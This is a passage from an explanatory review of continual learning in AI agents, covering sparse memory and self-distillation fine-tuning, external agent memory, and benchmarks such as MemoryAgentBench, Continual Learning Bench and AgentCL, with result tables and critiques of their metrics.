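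The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, cut the score by 89%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, cut it by 71%. Sparse memory fine-tuning cut it by 11%, and the model learned at least as much as with the other two methods.

The sparse method used a different optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) from the other methods, but it still forgot less when it used theirs, so the optimiser doesn't explain the result. When full fine-tuning used the sparse method's optimiser, it forgot less but also learned less.

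Most existing models have no such memory, which is a more practical obstacle. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to an already trained model with half a billion parameters and again found little forgetting. The best way of choosing slots depended on the task. Both papers tested small models on factual questions, so it is unclear whether a skill such as programming would fit into a few hundred slots.

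### Self-distillation and its limits

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, kept the ordinary architecture and changed the training target. Their method uses one model as both "teacher" and "student". The teacher receives a question and a worked example of the answer, while the student receives only the question. The student generates its own answer, and training moves its probability for each next word towards the teacher's. The model should drift less from its earlier behaviour than if it were trained on an expert's text, because the student generates the text and the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student.

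They trained Qwen2.5-7B on three skills separately and compared its average score on six older tests, which was 65.5 before training:

| New skill | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | Older tests | After self-distillation | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

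Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on the older tests by 5 to 12 points, and self-distillation lowered it by at most one. After self-distillation on science, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, but gains in programming and common-sense reasoning offset most of that drop in the average. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the instruction-following score to 35.3.

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Self-distillation reached 89% on direct questions and 98% on indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 80% on both. The indirect answers were much easier to infer than those in Shi's work, perhaps because the facts were new and the model had no old answers to replace. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning,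 and it did worse on a 3-billion-parameter model.

Newer work supports a weaker claim. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet et al., 2026) reports 1,200 training runs across two models and five tasks. Most versions of self-distillation preserved more old ability than ordinary fine-tuning that had learned the same amount. Ordinary fine-tuning usually learned the most, but it lowered scores on general tests by 3 to 21 points. On the two tasks that contradicted what the models already knew, such as arithmetic in base nine, training on text written by the teacher instead of the student added a median of 8 points, with almost no extra forgetting. This is apparently because the student's own answers stay too close to the behavior that training has to change.

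The results for longer sequences conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on their three skills in turn and saw no significant loss of the earlier ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. The model scored 56% on mathematics just after training on it, against 45% with a standard form of reinforcement learning. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before any training. A version with a faster-moving teacher collapsed almost completely after the third task. The model trained with reinforcement learning finished above the original model in every category.

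## MemoryAgentBench: recalling stored information and replacing what is out of date

Agents with external memory learn by saving text instead of changing weights, so they avoid this kind of damage. A new note about headphones can't harm the model's knowledge of grammar or history. But these agents can still fail at retention, because a search can miss a note, and at knowledge updating, because an outdated note stays beside its replacement until the system removes or marks it.

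### How external memory works

An agent with external memory writes, stores, retrieves and revises records. When writing a record, the agent or its harness chooses what to keep from a conversation or task. It may save the whole text or extract a short fact, such as "electronics prices are in cents". *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that later steps can't reliably recover information left out of the record.

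The store may be a folder of text files, a database or a knowledge graph, which holds facts as links between named things. When a new task arrives, the harness searches the store and adds the best matches to the context. A keyword search finds records that share words with the question. An embedding search represents the meaning of each record and of the question as lists of numbers and finds the records whose numbers are closest to the question's, so it can match a question about "cost" to a note about "prices". As the store grows, the harness has to choose from more records to fill the same few places in the context.

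Revising means changing the memory store when new information contradicts it. A system can overwrite the old record, delete it, or keep it with a label. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that revises its store between tasks. It looks for conflicting records about the same person or thing, archives the outdated one and links it to its replacement, so that later searches return only the current record.

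### The design of MemoryAgentBench

Early tests of agent memory mostly checked recall. In LoCoMo, released in 2024, an agent receives a long conversation and answers questions about it. The conversations are only about 9,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) note in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* that this length no longer challenges current models, which can simply read the whole conversation.

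Their own benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, uses texts of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens. The agent receives each text in chunks, with an instruction to memorise them, and gets the questions only after the last chunk. The 2,071 questions cover four abilities:

- *Accurate retrieval* is finding specific information in a long history, such as a detail from an old conversation.
- *Test-time learning* is picking up a new task from examples. The agent might read thousands of customer requests to a bank, each with a number for its category, and then label new requests.
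- *Long-range understanding* is grasping a text as a whole, for example by summarising a novel.
- *Selective forgetting* is answering from the newest version of a fact after reading versions that contradict each other.

The test-time learning tasks do involve learning, because the category numbers are arbitrary. GPT-4o-mini labelled about 1% of requests correctly without examples and 82% with them. But the agent gets all its examples in advance and never learns from the results of its own attempts.

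Hu and colleagues compared agents that keep as much of the history as possible in the context with agents that search a store. Some of the latter search once per question, while others search repeatedly and manage their own records. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| System | Accurate retrieval | Test-time learning | Long-range understanding | Selective forgetting, one fact | Selective forgetting, several facts |
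|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, history in context | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 78 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, history in context | 59.7 | 53.9 | 62.2 | 43 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, history in context | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 45 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with keyword search | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 48 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with HippoRAG-v2, a knowledge graph | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 54 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, a memory product | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 18 | 2 |

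The same change to an agent's memory could help one ability and harm another, as would be expected if the abilities are separate. Adding HippoRAG-v2 to GPT-4o-mini improved retrieval by 16 points but lowered test-time learning by 13 and long-range understanding by 10. An agent that reads only the ten best-matching chunks can find a detail, but it does not read the whole novel.

Mem0 did worse than the plain model on everything. The comparison is a little unfair because Hu and colleagues gave Mem0 and a few other slow systems larger chunks to save money, and smaller chunks usually helped retrieval in their tests. Still, *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison of 15 memory methods, also found that keeping the history in the context remained highly competitive. It found no single form of memory that worked well in every setting.

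### Selective forgetting

For selective forgetting, Hu and colleagues built numbered lists of facts from MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs real facts with invented replacements. The shortest list has 455 statements and the longest 18,332. *MoM* (2026) finds that 55% to 63% of the facts in three of the four lists change at least once. The instructions tell the agent that facts with higher numbers are newer, that the newest version is correct and that it should ignore the real world.

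The test measures knowledge updating rather than forgetting, so its name is slightly misleading. An agent can keep every old statement and still get full marks if it answers from the newest one.

In the shortest list, statement 158 gives the capital of India as New Delhi, and statement 341 gives it as Grosseto, a town in Italy. An agent asked for India's capital needs only that update to answer "Grosseto".

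Other questions require several facts. One asks which country Michael Mantler's musical genre comes from. Mantler is a jazz composer, but the list changes his genre to post-punk and post-punk's country of origin to Canada, so the correct answer is Canada. An agent that accepts only the new genre will answer the United Kingdom, and an agent that accepts neither change will answer the United States.

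On the longest list, the best system that Hu and colleagues tested correctly answered 78% of the single-fact questions and 28% of the several-fact questions. Length is a large part of the difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 80% of the several-fact questions on the shortest list but only 14% on the next one, which is about five times as long. Stronger instructions to always overwrite the earlier fact hardly helped GPT-4.1-mini, whose score went from 36% to 40% on single-fact questions and from 5% to 4% on several-fact questions.

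### A simple program that beats the models

For *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that contains no language model and learns nothing. It reads each statement, keeps the newest value for each fact and follows the links from one fact to the next. It correctly answered 80% of the 800 questions across all four lists. On the longest list, it got 88% of the single-fact questions and 36% of the others right, more than any system in Hu and colleagues' main comparison.

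The test mostly measures how well a model keeps track of stored information. Language models were bad at this, which is useful to know because an agent with months of notes has a lot to keep track of. But a high score would be only weak evidence that an agent can judge which of two conflicting records to trust.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also examined the questions their program got wrong. For 67 of them, the official answer depends on a statement that a later one had replaced. One question asks for the capital of the country that gave rise to the sport of Rogério Ceni, a Brazilian footballer. According to the list, that country is India and its latest capital is Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi. This is probably because the list combines changes written for different questions, so a change made for one can make the official answer to another out of date.

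These questions make up 34 of the 100 several-fact questions on the longest list, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would score only about 66%. But they don't explain o4-mini's sharp drop, since there are only 4 on the shortest list and 13 on the next.

Errors on single facts also compound. If an agent gets each fact right 78% of the time, it will get two right 61% of the time and four right 37% of the time. GPT-5-mini answered 28 questions correctly, which is about 42% of the 66 questions whose answers fit the rule, assuming all 28 were among them. Its low score may therefore reflect ordinary errors on single facts more than any special difficulty in combining them.

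On the shortest list of facts, GPT-4o correctly answered 92% of the questions that needed a single fact but only 28% of those that needed more than one. Hu and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens, so GPT-4o had no room to write out its reasoning. Models with facts edited into their weights had similar trouble drawing conclusions without writing out the steps.

### Newer results on selective forgetting

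In the October 2026 paper by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 90% of the single-fact questions and 60% of the others, averaged over the four lists. It correctly answered 85% of the questions that the simple program solved, but only 10% of the 67 whose official answers conflict with the rule. A low score on those 67 doesn't indicate a bad memory, because an agent has to break the rule to match the official answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so the best current models may do considerably better.

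Other researchers have moved the choice between versions of a fact out of the language model. *MemTxn* (2026) changes only which versions the model can see. This raised F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, by 17 to 24 points compared with ordinary embedding search. The gains were larger on single-fact questions. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, likewise separate the search for evidence from the choice between versions. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), accuracy rose by 10.8 points when a fixed rule picked the statement with the highest number.

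These fixes are sensible when the newer information is always correct. In an office, a newer message may be wrong or apply only to one warehouse. Continual Learning Bench, whose database changes midway, is closer to that situation than a numbered list is.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many errors come from outdated knowledge, because a wrong answer may have nothing to do with the old fact. *MoM* therefore reports a stale-answer rate, which is how often the agent gives an earlier value of a changed fact when the correct answer is the latest one. If an agent scores 60%, a stale-answer rate of 35% means that most of its errors are failures to update, while a rate of 5% means that most have another cause.

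### Invalid facts and inaccessible records

After the shop switches its electronics prices to dollars, the data agent's old note about cents is no longer valid, but the agent can still find it. The agent also saves a new note about dollars. Months later, that note ranks eleventh in a search that returns ten records, so it is no longer accessible even though it is still valid. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls losing access to a record that nobody deleted "functional forgetting".

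Either problem can make the agent divide a dollar price by 100. Fixing the invalid fact requires recording when it stopped being true, while fixing the inaccessible record requires a better search or fewer records in the store.

Deleting the old note would stop the agent from using it, but the agent might then be unable to explain why the figures in last spring's report are a hundred times larger. It is usually better to keep the note and record the dates when it applied. MemoryAgentBench's selective forgetting questions concern only the latest state of the list, so an agent that deletes every replaced fact can score as well as one that keeps an accurate history.

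### From a stored record to a better outcome

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes four steps at which an agent can fail to benefit from an experience. The agent must preserve a record of the experience, retrieve it when it is relevant, and use it in its reasoning or actions, and that use must improve the outcome.

Suppose a colleague tells the shop's agent to leave out the cancelled orders in the refunds table, and the agent saves a note. A month later, someone asks what share of headphones customers return. The harness finds the note and puts it in the context, so the agent has passed the first two steps. But the agent copies an old query that counts the cancelled orders, just as it would have without the note, and reports 12% when the true figure is 7%.

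If a tester had asked what the refunds table contains, the agent would have mentioned the cancelled orders and got full marks. Recall scores overstate learning in this way because the question indicates which note matters, whereas in ordinary work the agent has to realise that for itself. Using an outdated note can also make an answer worse, for example if the agent subtracts cancelled orders that the shop has since removed from the table.

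To measure the last step, a tester computes the agent's gain twice, just after the lesson and again later:

share of gain retained = gain after a delay and further learning / gain just after the lesson

If the note improves accuracy on refund questions by 20 points at first and by 5 points a month later, the agent has retained a quarter of the gain. The ratio makes sense only if the first gain is positive. Otherwise the agent did not learn from the note and has no gain to retain.

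There is good evidence that agents often answer incorrectly even after retrieving the information they need. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a keyword-search agent based on GPT-4o-mini on the selective forgetting questions. For 496 of the 800 questions, the search returned every statement the simple program used, but the agent answered only 262 of those questions correctly. The researchers recorded only the answers, so they can't tell whether the agent ignored the statements or misread them.

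*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* gives a similar reason for caution. Six memory systems scored 100% on single-fact questions when the correct answer only had to appear among the top ten results. A system can pass that check even if it also returns the outdated version. On questions that needed several facts, the same systems scored 17% to 19% with the second-shortest list. One probable reason is that such questions don't name everything the agent must look up. For example, "post-punk" doesn't appear in the question about Mantler, so a single search may not find where post-punk comes from.

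*DolphinBench* (2026) tests all four steps by giving the agent a task. For example, the tester tells the agent to post an update in the team's channel rather than asking which messaging platform the team uses. The researchers checked that an agent could complete each task when they supplied the relevant history and failed when they withheld it. Without this check, impossible tasks may lower the score, and tasks that need no memory may raise it. The best agent completed 71% of the tasks.

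### Tests that add feedback and time

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) added feedback to recall tests. It combined 11 datasets, including LoCoMo, with tasks such as legal questions and creative writing. A language model played the user and commented on the agent's answers to one set of cases, and the researchers then tested the agent on different cases. To improve on the new cases, the agent had to learn how to do the tasks from criticism of its earlier answers.

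Ai and colleagues tested three dedicated memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, mainly with the small model Qwen3-8B. These systems beat plain keyword search on LoCoMo, but none consistently beat plain search across the whole benchmark. The researchers think this is partly because designers tailored the systems to tests like LoCoMo, which have long inputs and short answers. The systems also stored feedback from a simulated user as if it were just another fact. Real users' feedback might help more or less than simulated feedback, but the result is a good reason not to choose a memory system by its recall score.

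AgentMemoryBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, adds repeated measurement over time. It has separate modes for improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and conflicts between old and new knowledge. It mixes programming, web tasks and long conversations in one stream, so the agent must remember a user's preferences while it learns other work. Testing the same agent in all five modes could show whether a change that improves retention also makes the agent slower to replace outdated information.

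## Continual Learning Bench: the same agent with and without its past experience

A recall score doesn't show how much worse an agent would have done without its memory. Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues published in June 2026, measures that difference directly. In the stateful run, a system works through a sequence of related problems and keeps its experience. In the stateless run, the tester resets it before each problem. (An unrelated benchmark called CL-bench tests whether models can learn from material supplied in their context.)

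### Six kinds of work with something to learn

The researchers built new sequences of problems because stringing together questions from an existing test would not work. In competition mathematics, for example, solving one problem hardly helps with the next (Asawa, 2026, *Beyond Static Intelligence*). The problems in each new sequence share a hidden structure that an agent can discover as it works but could not have learned in training.

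| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the frequencies really in use |
| Software repair | 19 | The layout and habits of two Python projects | Steps saved, if the fix works |
| Disease studies | 20 | What predicts survival from an invented disease | Improvement on a naive estimate |
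| Database questions | 40 | The structure and quirks of the data | Queries saved, if the answer is right |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Average winnings per hand |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effects of prices | Accuracy of five-year forecasts |

Two of the researchers reviewed each task. Two or three specialists in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether early lessons would help later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. Each specialist spent about two hours on every round of review.

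Radio monitoring is a well-designed task because it separates learning from prior skill. Without memory, all 12 systems scored 0.22 out of 1, because none could report a transmitter that was silent during the current scan. Any difference between their scores with memory must therefore come from how they used earlier scans. Poker separates learning from prior skill less cleanly, because the systems' results already varied without memory, from 37 to 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) won over the 120 hands.

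### The database task, question by question

The database covers office products, electronics and musical instruments, with 50,000 products from each. Its column names are short and obscure, such as "prc" for the price and "vrf" for whether the reviewer bought the product. The three groups also differ in structure. For example, electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments has no table of categories.

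The agent receives a question in plain English, such as how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it submits an answer. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, and a wrong one scores zero.

An agent that already knows the name of the electronics review table and the meaning of "vrf" can answer after one query and score 0.93. A copy without that experience might need two or three more queries to find these things out, so it would score between 0.73 and 0.80 even though its answer is also correct.

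After question 20, a migration changes the database. Electronics gets a new column of updated prices, "prc_v2", but keeps the old price column. The attributes table for musical instruments loses some rows and its name gets the suffix "_legacy", while a new table takes over its role. The dates of instrument reviews move into separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear.

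An agent that still uses the old price column will therefore get a plausible number and no error message. But according to Asawa and colleagues, the agent learns that a migration has happened and gets feedback when its answers are wrong. It has to work out which of its lessons are now false and keep the rest, so the second half of the task tests knowledge updating as well as retention.

### Gain and normalised gain

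Gain, as before, is the stateful score minus the stateless score. (EBR-bench uses a different comparison, between a system after many practice games and the same system after almost none.)

The six tasks use different scales, so the researchers divide by the room each system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (mean stateful score − mean stateless score) / (maximum score − mean stateless score)

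On the database task, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 without memory and 0.551 with it. Its normalised gain was 0.346 / 0.795, or about 44%.

The division affects comparisons between strong and weak models. Suppose the maximum is 1.0 and a weak model's average rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. If a strong model's average rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%. Both improved by 0.15, which corresponds to about two queries per question in the database task, but by normalised gain the strong model appears to have learned three times as much.

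This is partly justified, since the strong model closed three quarters of its remaining gap and the last improvements may be the hardest. But the formula also magnifies random error, especially for strong models. An error of 0.03 in the stateful average moves the weak model's result by 5 points and the strong model's by 15, so the plain gain is also useful when comparing models of very different strength. The magnified error was a minor problem for the database results in June because no system averaged more than 0.21 without memory, but it will get worse as models improve.

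Some of the maximum scores are also unattainable. To average 1.0 on the database task, an agent would have to answer all 40 questions without running any queries, which is impossible when a question requires counting reviews it hasn't seen. A maximum score on the software task would require fixing every bug in one step. A normalised gain of 25% is therefore closer to the practical limit than it sounds.

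A system can also get a high gain by starting badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system on the disease studies. Yet its estimates with notes were worse than using the study's average survival rate for every group of patients, and its estimates without notes were worse still. For this reason the researchers also report normalised reward, which puts the stateful score on a scale where 0% is GPT-5.4's score without memory and 100% is the maximum score.

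### The results

"Full history" in this table means the agent keeps everything from earlier problems in its context, up to the context limit. With a notepad, the agent updates its own notes at each step. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after each problem. The figures are averages over the six tasks, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Model | Normalised gain, % | Normalised reward, % | Cost of a full run |
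|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $32 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $8 |
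| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest average gain, 25.4%. Its normalised gains on each task, worked out here from the raw totals, were 71% on furniture sales, between 23% and 25% on the database, radio and software tasks, 7% on the disease studies and 3% on poker. Furniture sales has only 12 problems but counts as much towards the average as poker, which has 120 hands. Without furniture sales, the average would be about 16%.

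Average performance was worse with experience in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task, although many of these losses were small enough to be due to chance. The largest loss, in poker, was too big to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds when it started each hand afresh and only 115 when it kept a notepad.

Nearly every system failed at the disease studies. The specialists had judged the hidden structure learnable, but spurious correlations in the individual studies seem to have misled the systems. The agent also gets no score between studies and has to learn from whether the studies agree with each other. That is much weaker feedback than it gets in the database task, so a low gain here may reflect the task as much as the systems.

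### Whether full history beats memory tools

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms systems designed to manage memory. The top row of the table supports this, but the fairest comparisons, which hold the model constant, are less clear.

On GPT-5.4, full history and Mem0 scored about the same (20.1% and 20.2%) and cost the same. Full history did better than the notepad and ACE, though its interval slightly overlaps ACE's. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history beat the notepad by 7 points, but its difference from Claude Code was within the margin of error. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad was slightly ahead. Five runs per task are too few to reliably rank systems whose intervals overlap, though those systems may still differ in quality.

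The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the researchers ran the stateless baseline only once and treated it as exact. They ran each stateful system five times, usually shuffling the problems within each stage, except for Codex, which mostly had a single stateful run. On the software task, GPT-5.4's stateless total ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the memory tool attached. Mem0's gain on that task was 2.3 higher than full history's, and more than half the difference came from Mem0's lower baseline.

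Full history and Mem0 tied on GPT-5.4, but they did better on different tasks. Full history had a normalised gain of 38% on radio monitoring, against 20% for Mem0, and also did better on furniture sales. Mem0 led by 36% to 24% on the database task and by 27% to 7% on software repair. This may be because a few retrieved facts are enough to write a query or find a file, while mapping transmitters requires evidence from many scans.

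Asawa and colleagues also maintain a public leaderboard. In late November 2026, it still listed the same 12 systems, with somewhat different averages. On GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a gain of 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for full history. Claude Code and full history both had a gain of 24.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The results support a more modest conclusion, that spending more on memory management mostly didn't lead to more learning. ACE was the most expensive system and had one of the lowest gains. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview with Asawa, describes one memory system as having eight times the cost and a third of the gain, but no two systems in the results fit that description. ACE cost eight times as much as full history on Gemini 3 Flash, which had about twice ACE's gain. The system with three times ACE's gain cost half as much as ACE.

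Asawa suggested that the memory tools did badly because they can fill the context with irrelevant material, and because a model may tend not to revise notes it has already written. He called this intuition rather than a complete answer. In the earlier interview, he said that designers of these systems had lacked a clear measure of learning to aim for.

### Stability and plasticity

Gain can come from carrying old lessons into a new situation or from adapting quickly once there. To separate the two, the researchers divide each sequence at its changes, such as the database migration or the arrival of a new poker opponent. The first problem of each stage measures *stability*, because the agent has only its earlier experience to rely on. The remaining problems measure *plasticity*, because the agent has already had some experience of the new stage:

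stability = (share of problems that open a stage) × (their mean gain) / (maximum score − mean stateless score)

plasticity = (share of all other problems) × (their mean gain) / (maximum score − mean stateless score)

Stability and plasticity add up to normalised gain. In the database task, questions 1 and 21 each open a stage, and together they make up 5% of the sequence. Suppose an agent averages 0.20 without memory, and its mean gain is 0.10 on those two questions and 0.30 on the other 38. Its stability is 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.6%, and its plasticity is 0.95 × 0.30 / 0.80 = 35.6%.

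Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, though it adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the current stage. Full history tied with Mem0 on GPT-5.4, but its low stability suggests it would be of little use in a workplace that changes often, because it would have to start again after each change.

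But the stability score is based on very little data. Going by the stages in the task descriptions, only about 20 of the 301 problems come first in a stage. Six of those are also the first in their sequence, so the agent has nothing to remember yet. For the database, stability depends almost entirely on question 21.

The measures' names can also be misleading. If an agent learns a table's name at question 3 and uses it at question 19, the benefit counts as plasticity, even though the agent had to retain the name. The poker sequence is a better test of retention, because two of the opponents return after the agent has played others. Comparing the agent's first few hands against one of these opponents when they first meet and when the opponent returns would show how much the agent had retained.

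### How agents misuse feedback

One of the two kinds of failure was that some agents held on to early beliefs. In Snorkel AI's interview, Asawa says that models worked out the database's quirks but had trouble allowing for the possibility that these had changed, even after being told about the migration.

Other agents gave too much weight to the latest result. In the furniture task, one agent decided that its last forecast for king-size beds in New York had been too high, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. Its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936. The agent then decided that the new forecast was too low, and raised its figure for 2039 from 228 to 499. The score covers 75 forecasts and doesn't show whether any one of them was too high or too low, so it didn't support the agent's conclusion. A forecast between the two would have made better use of both results.

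An agent with a notepad failed differently in the disease studies. Each study leaves out some of the variables that define the patient groups, so the agent has to fill the gaps from earlier studies. At the 15th study, it dismissed 28 of the 36 groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same survival estimates. It had seen the relevant definitions in earlier studies but failed to recognize that they applied. It scored 0.005, when the average maximum was 0.162.

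### Results with newer models

Anthropic used the benchmark when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Asawa, a system that used Fable to manage its own memory did better than the same kind of system with Opus or Sonnet. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn't Enough*, a second-hand summary of an article by Lance Martin, reports that on the database task Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded failures and guesses. Opus 4.7 wrote down what it was unsure of, but typically verified only about 17% of it. Fable 5 verified up to 73% and turned the results into general rules. The 17% is a typical result while the 73% is a best result, and both describe the notes rather than the gain. Better notes could still plausibly lead to more learning.

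Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, tested newer models on a harder arrangement. They mixed all 301 problems with 97 banking conversations and did not tell the agent which task each problem came from. In one condition the agent kept a single history of everything. In another, a language model sorted the problems into groups as they arrived, and the agent saw only the history of the relevant group. The full system could also choose a different type of memory for each group. These are the normalised rewards, in per cent:

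| Model | No memory | One shared history | Sorted histories | Sorted, with a choice of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −5.5 | −3.0 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0 | 16.8 | 38.7 | 46.4 |

A single shared history barely helped, so the good results from full history in June depended on each agent doing only one kind of work. Most of the improvement came from sorting the histories. Choosing the type of memory added 0 to 8 points, but this gain may not carry over to other work because the researchers selected the types while developing their system on this benchmark.

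The table also shows why reward is a poor measure of learning. With sorted histories, Claude Opus 5 scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.7, but it was already 12 points ahead without any memory. The histories helped both models by about the same amount, 16 points for Opus 5 and 15 for Opus 4.7. The scores aren't comparable with those from June because the mix of problems is different.

A memory tool can also beat full history on the original, unmixed sequences. In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) first measured how often stored lessons do harm by removing one entry at a time from an agent's memory and comparing the agent's later scores with and without that entry. Across four memory systems and three of the tasks, between 12% and 33% of the entries significantly lowered later scores. Mem0 had the smallest share of harmful entries, at 12% to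 13%.

Their own system, RIKA, is more selective about what it lets the agent read. If an agent inspects a table and finds that it stores times in milliseconds, RIKA accepts the fact immediately. It accepts a general rule drawn from one question, such as "pending orders never count as revenue", only after later problems support it. RIKA keeps a running count of the evidence for and against each claim and withdraws the claim if the count falls too low. This lets the agent discard a claim that a migration has made false.

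RIKA had the highest overall score on all four models that Huang and Ma tested, ahead of full history, Mem0 and ACE. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had both done reasonably well with full history in June. The early advantage of full history therefore seems due more to the quality of the memory tools available at the time than to any general weakness of memory tools.

### Short sequences and fixed weights

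The sequences have between 12 and 120 problems, which is short compared with months of work. Asawa acknowledges that this may favour agents that keep their full history, since the tasks may be too short to expose their limits. Such an agent will eventually run out of context or have to pay to reread thousands of old problems. Longer sequences are planned, but they cost more to run and are harder for specialists to check.

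None of these 12 systems changes its weights, but the comparison would work just as well for one that did, since the tester could restore the original weights before each stateless problem. Asawa expects that such systems will eventually be able to perform better than those with fixed weights, but the benchmark doesn't yet offer evidence for that. It also lacks a published human score, which would show how much of the hidden structure a competent newcomer could learn in 40 questions.

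Gain also can't show which earlier problem helped with which later one. An agent that uses three fewer queries on question 12 may be using what it learned from question 2, question 11 or both. Tracing this requires a benchmark that controls how its tasks relate to each other, as AgentCL does.

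## AgentCL: whether what an agent learns carries over to new tasks

Suppose the shop's agent spends Monday on refund queries and Tuesday on product descriptions, and its descriptions are no better than those of a copy that skipped Monday. The shop can't tell from this whether the agent can apply what it learns to new tasks, because refund queries contain little that would help anyone write a description. A lack of improvement counts against the agent only if the earlier task contained something useful for the later one, and in an arbitrary list of tasks, nobody knows whether it did.

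The forward transfer formula has this weakness because it averages over whatever tasks are in the sequence. Moving the boundaries between tasks also changes the measured transfer and forgetting, as *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) warns. When an agent applies its headphones lesson to loudspeakers, the improvement counts as transfer if every product group is its own task, but as getting better at the same task if the shop treats all database questions as one.

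### Sequences with something to reuse

In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built *compositional* streams, which are task sequences designed so that partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks can be reused in later ones. A *naive* stream is an ordinary sequence without that guarantee. If an agent gains nothing from a compositional stream, it has failed to use earlier work that could have helped.

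The programming tasks use benchmarks from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024), which pair a base problem with a harder one that requires its solution. For example, the base problem might ask for a function that converts cents to dollars, and the harder one for a program that totals an order in both units. o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 96.2% of the original HumanEval problems but 76.2% of the harder problems paired with them. An agent that remembers its solution to the base problem has less left to do on the harder one.

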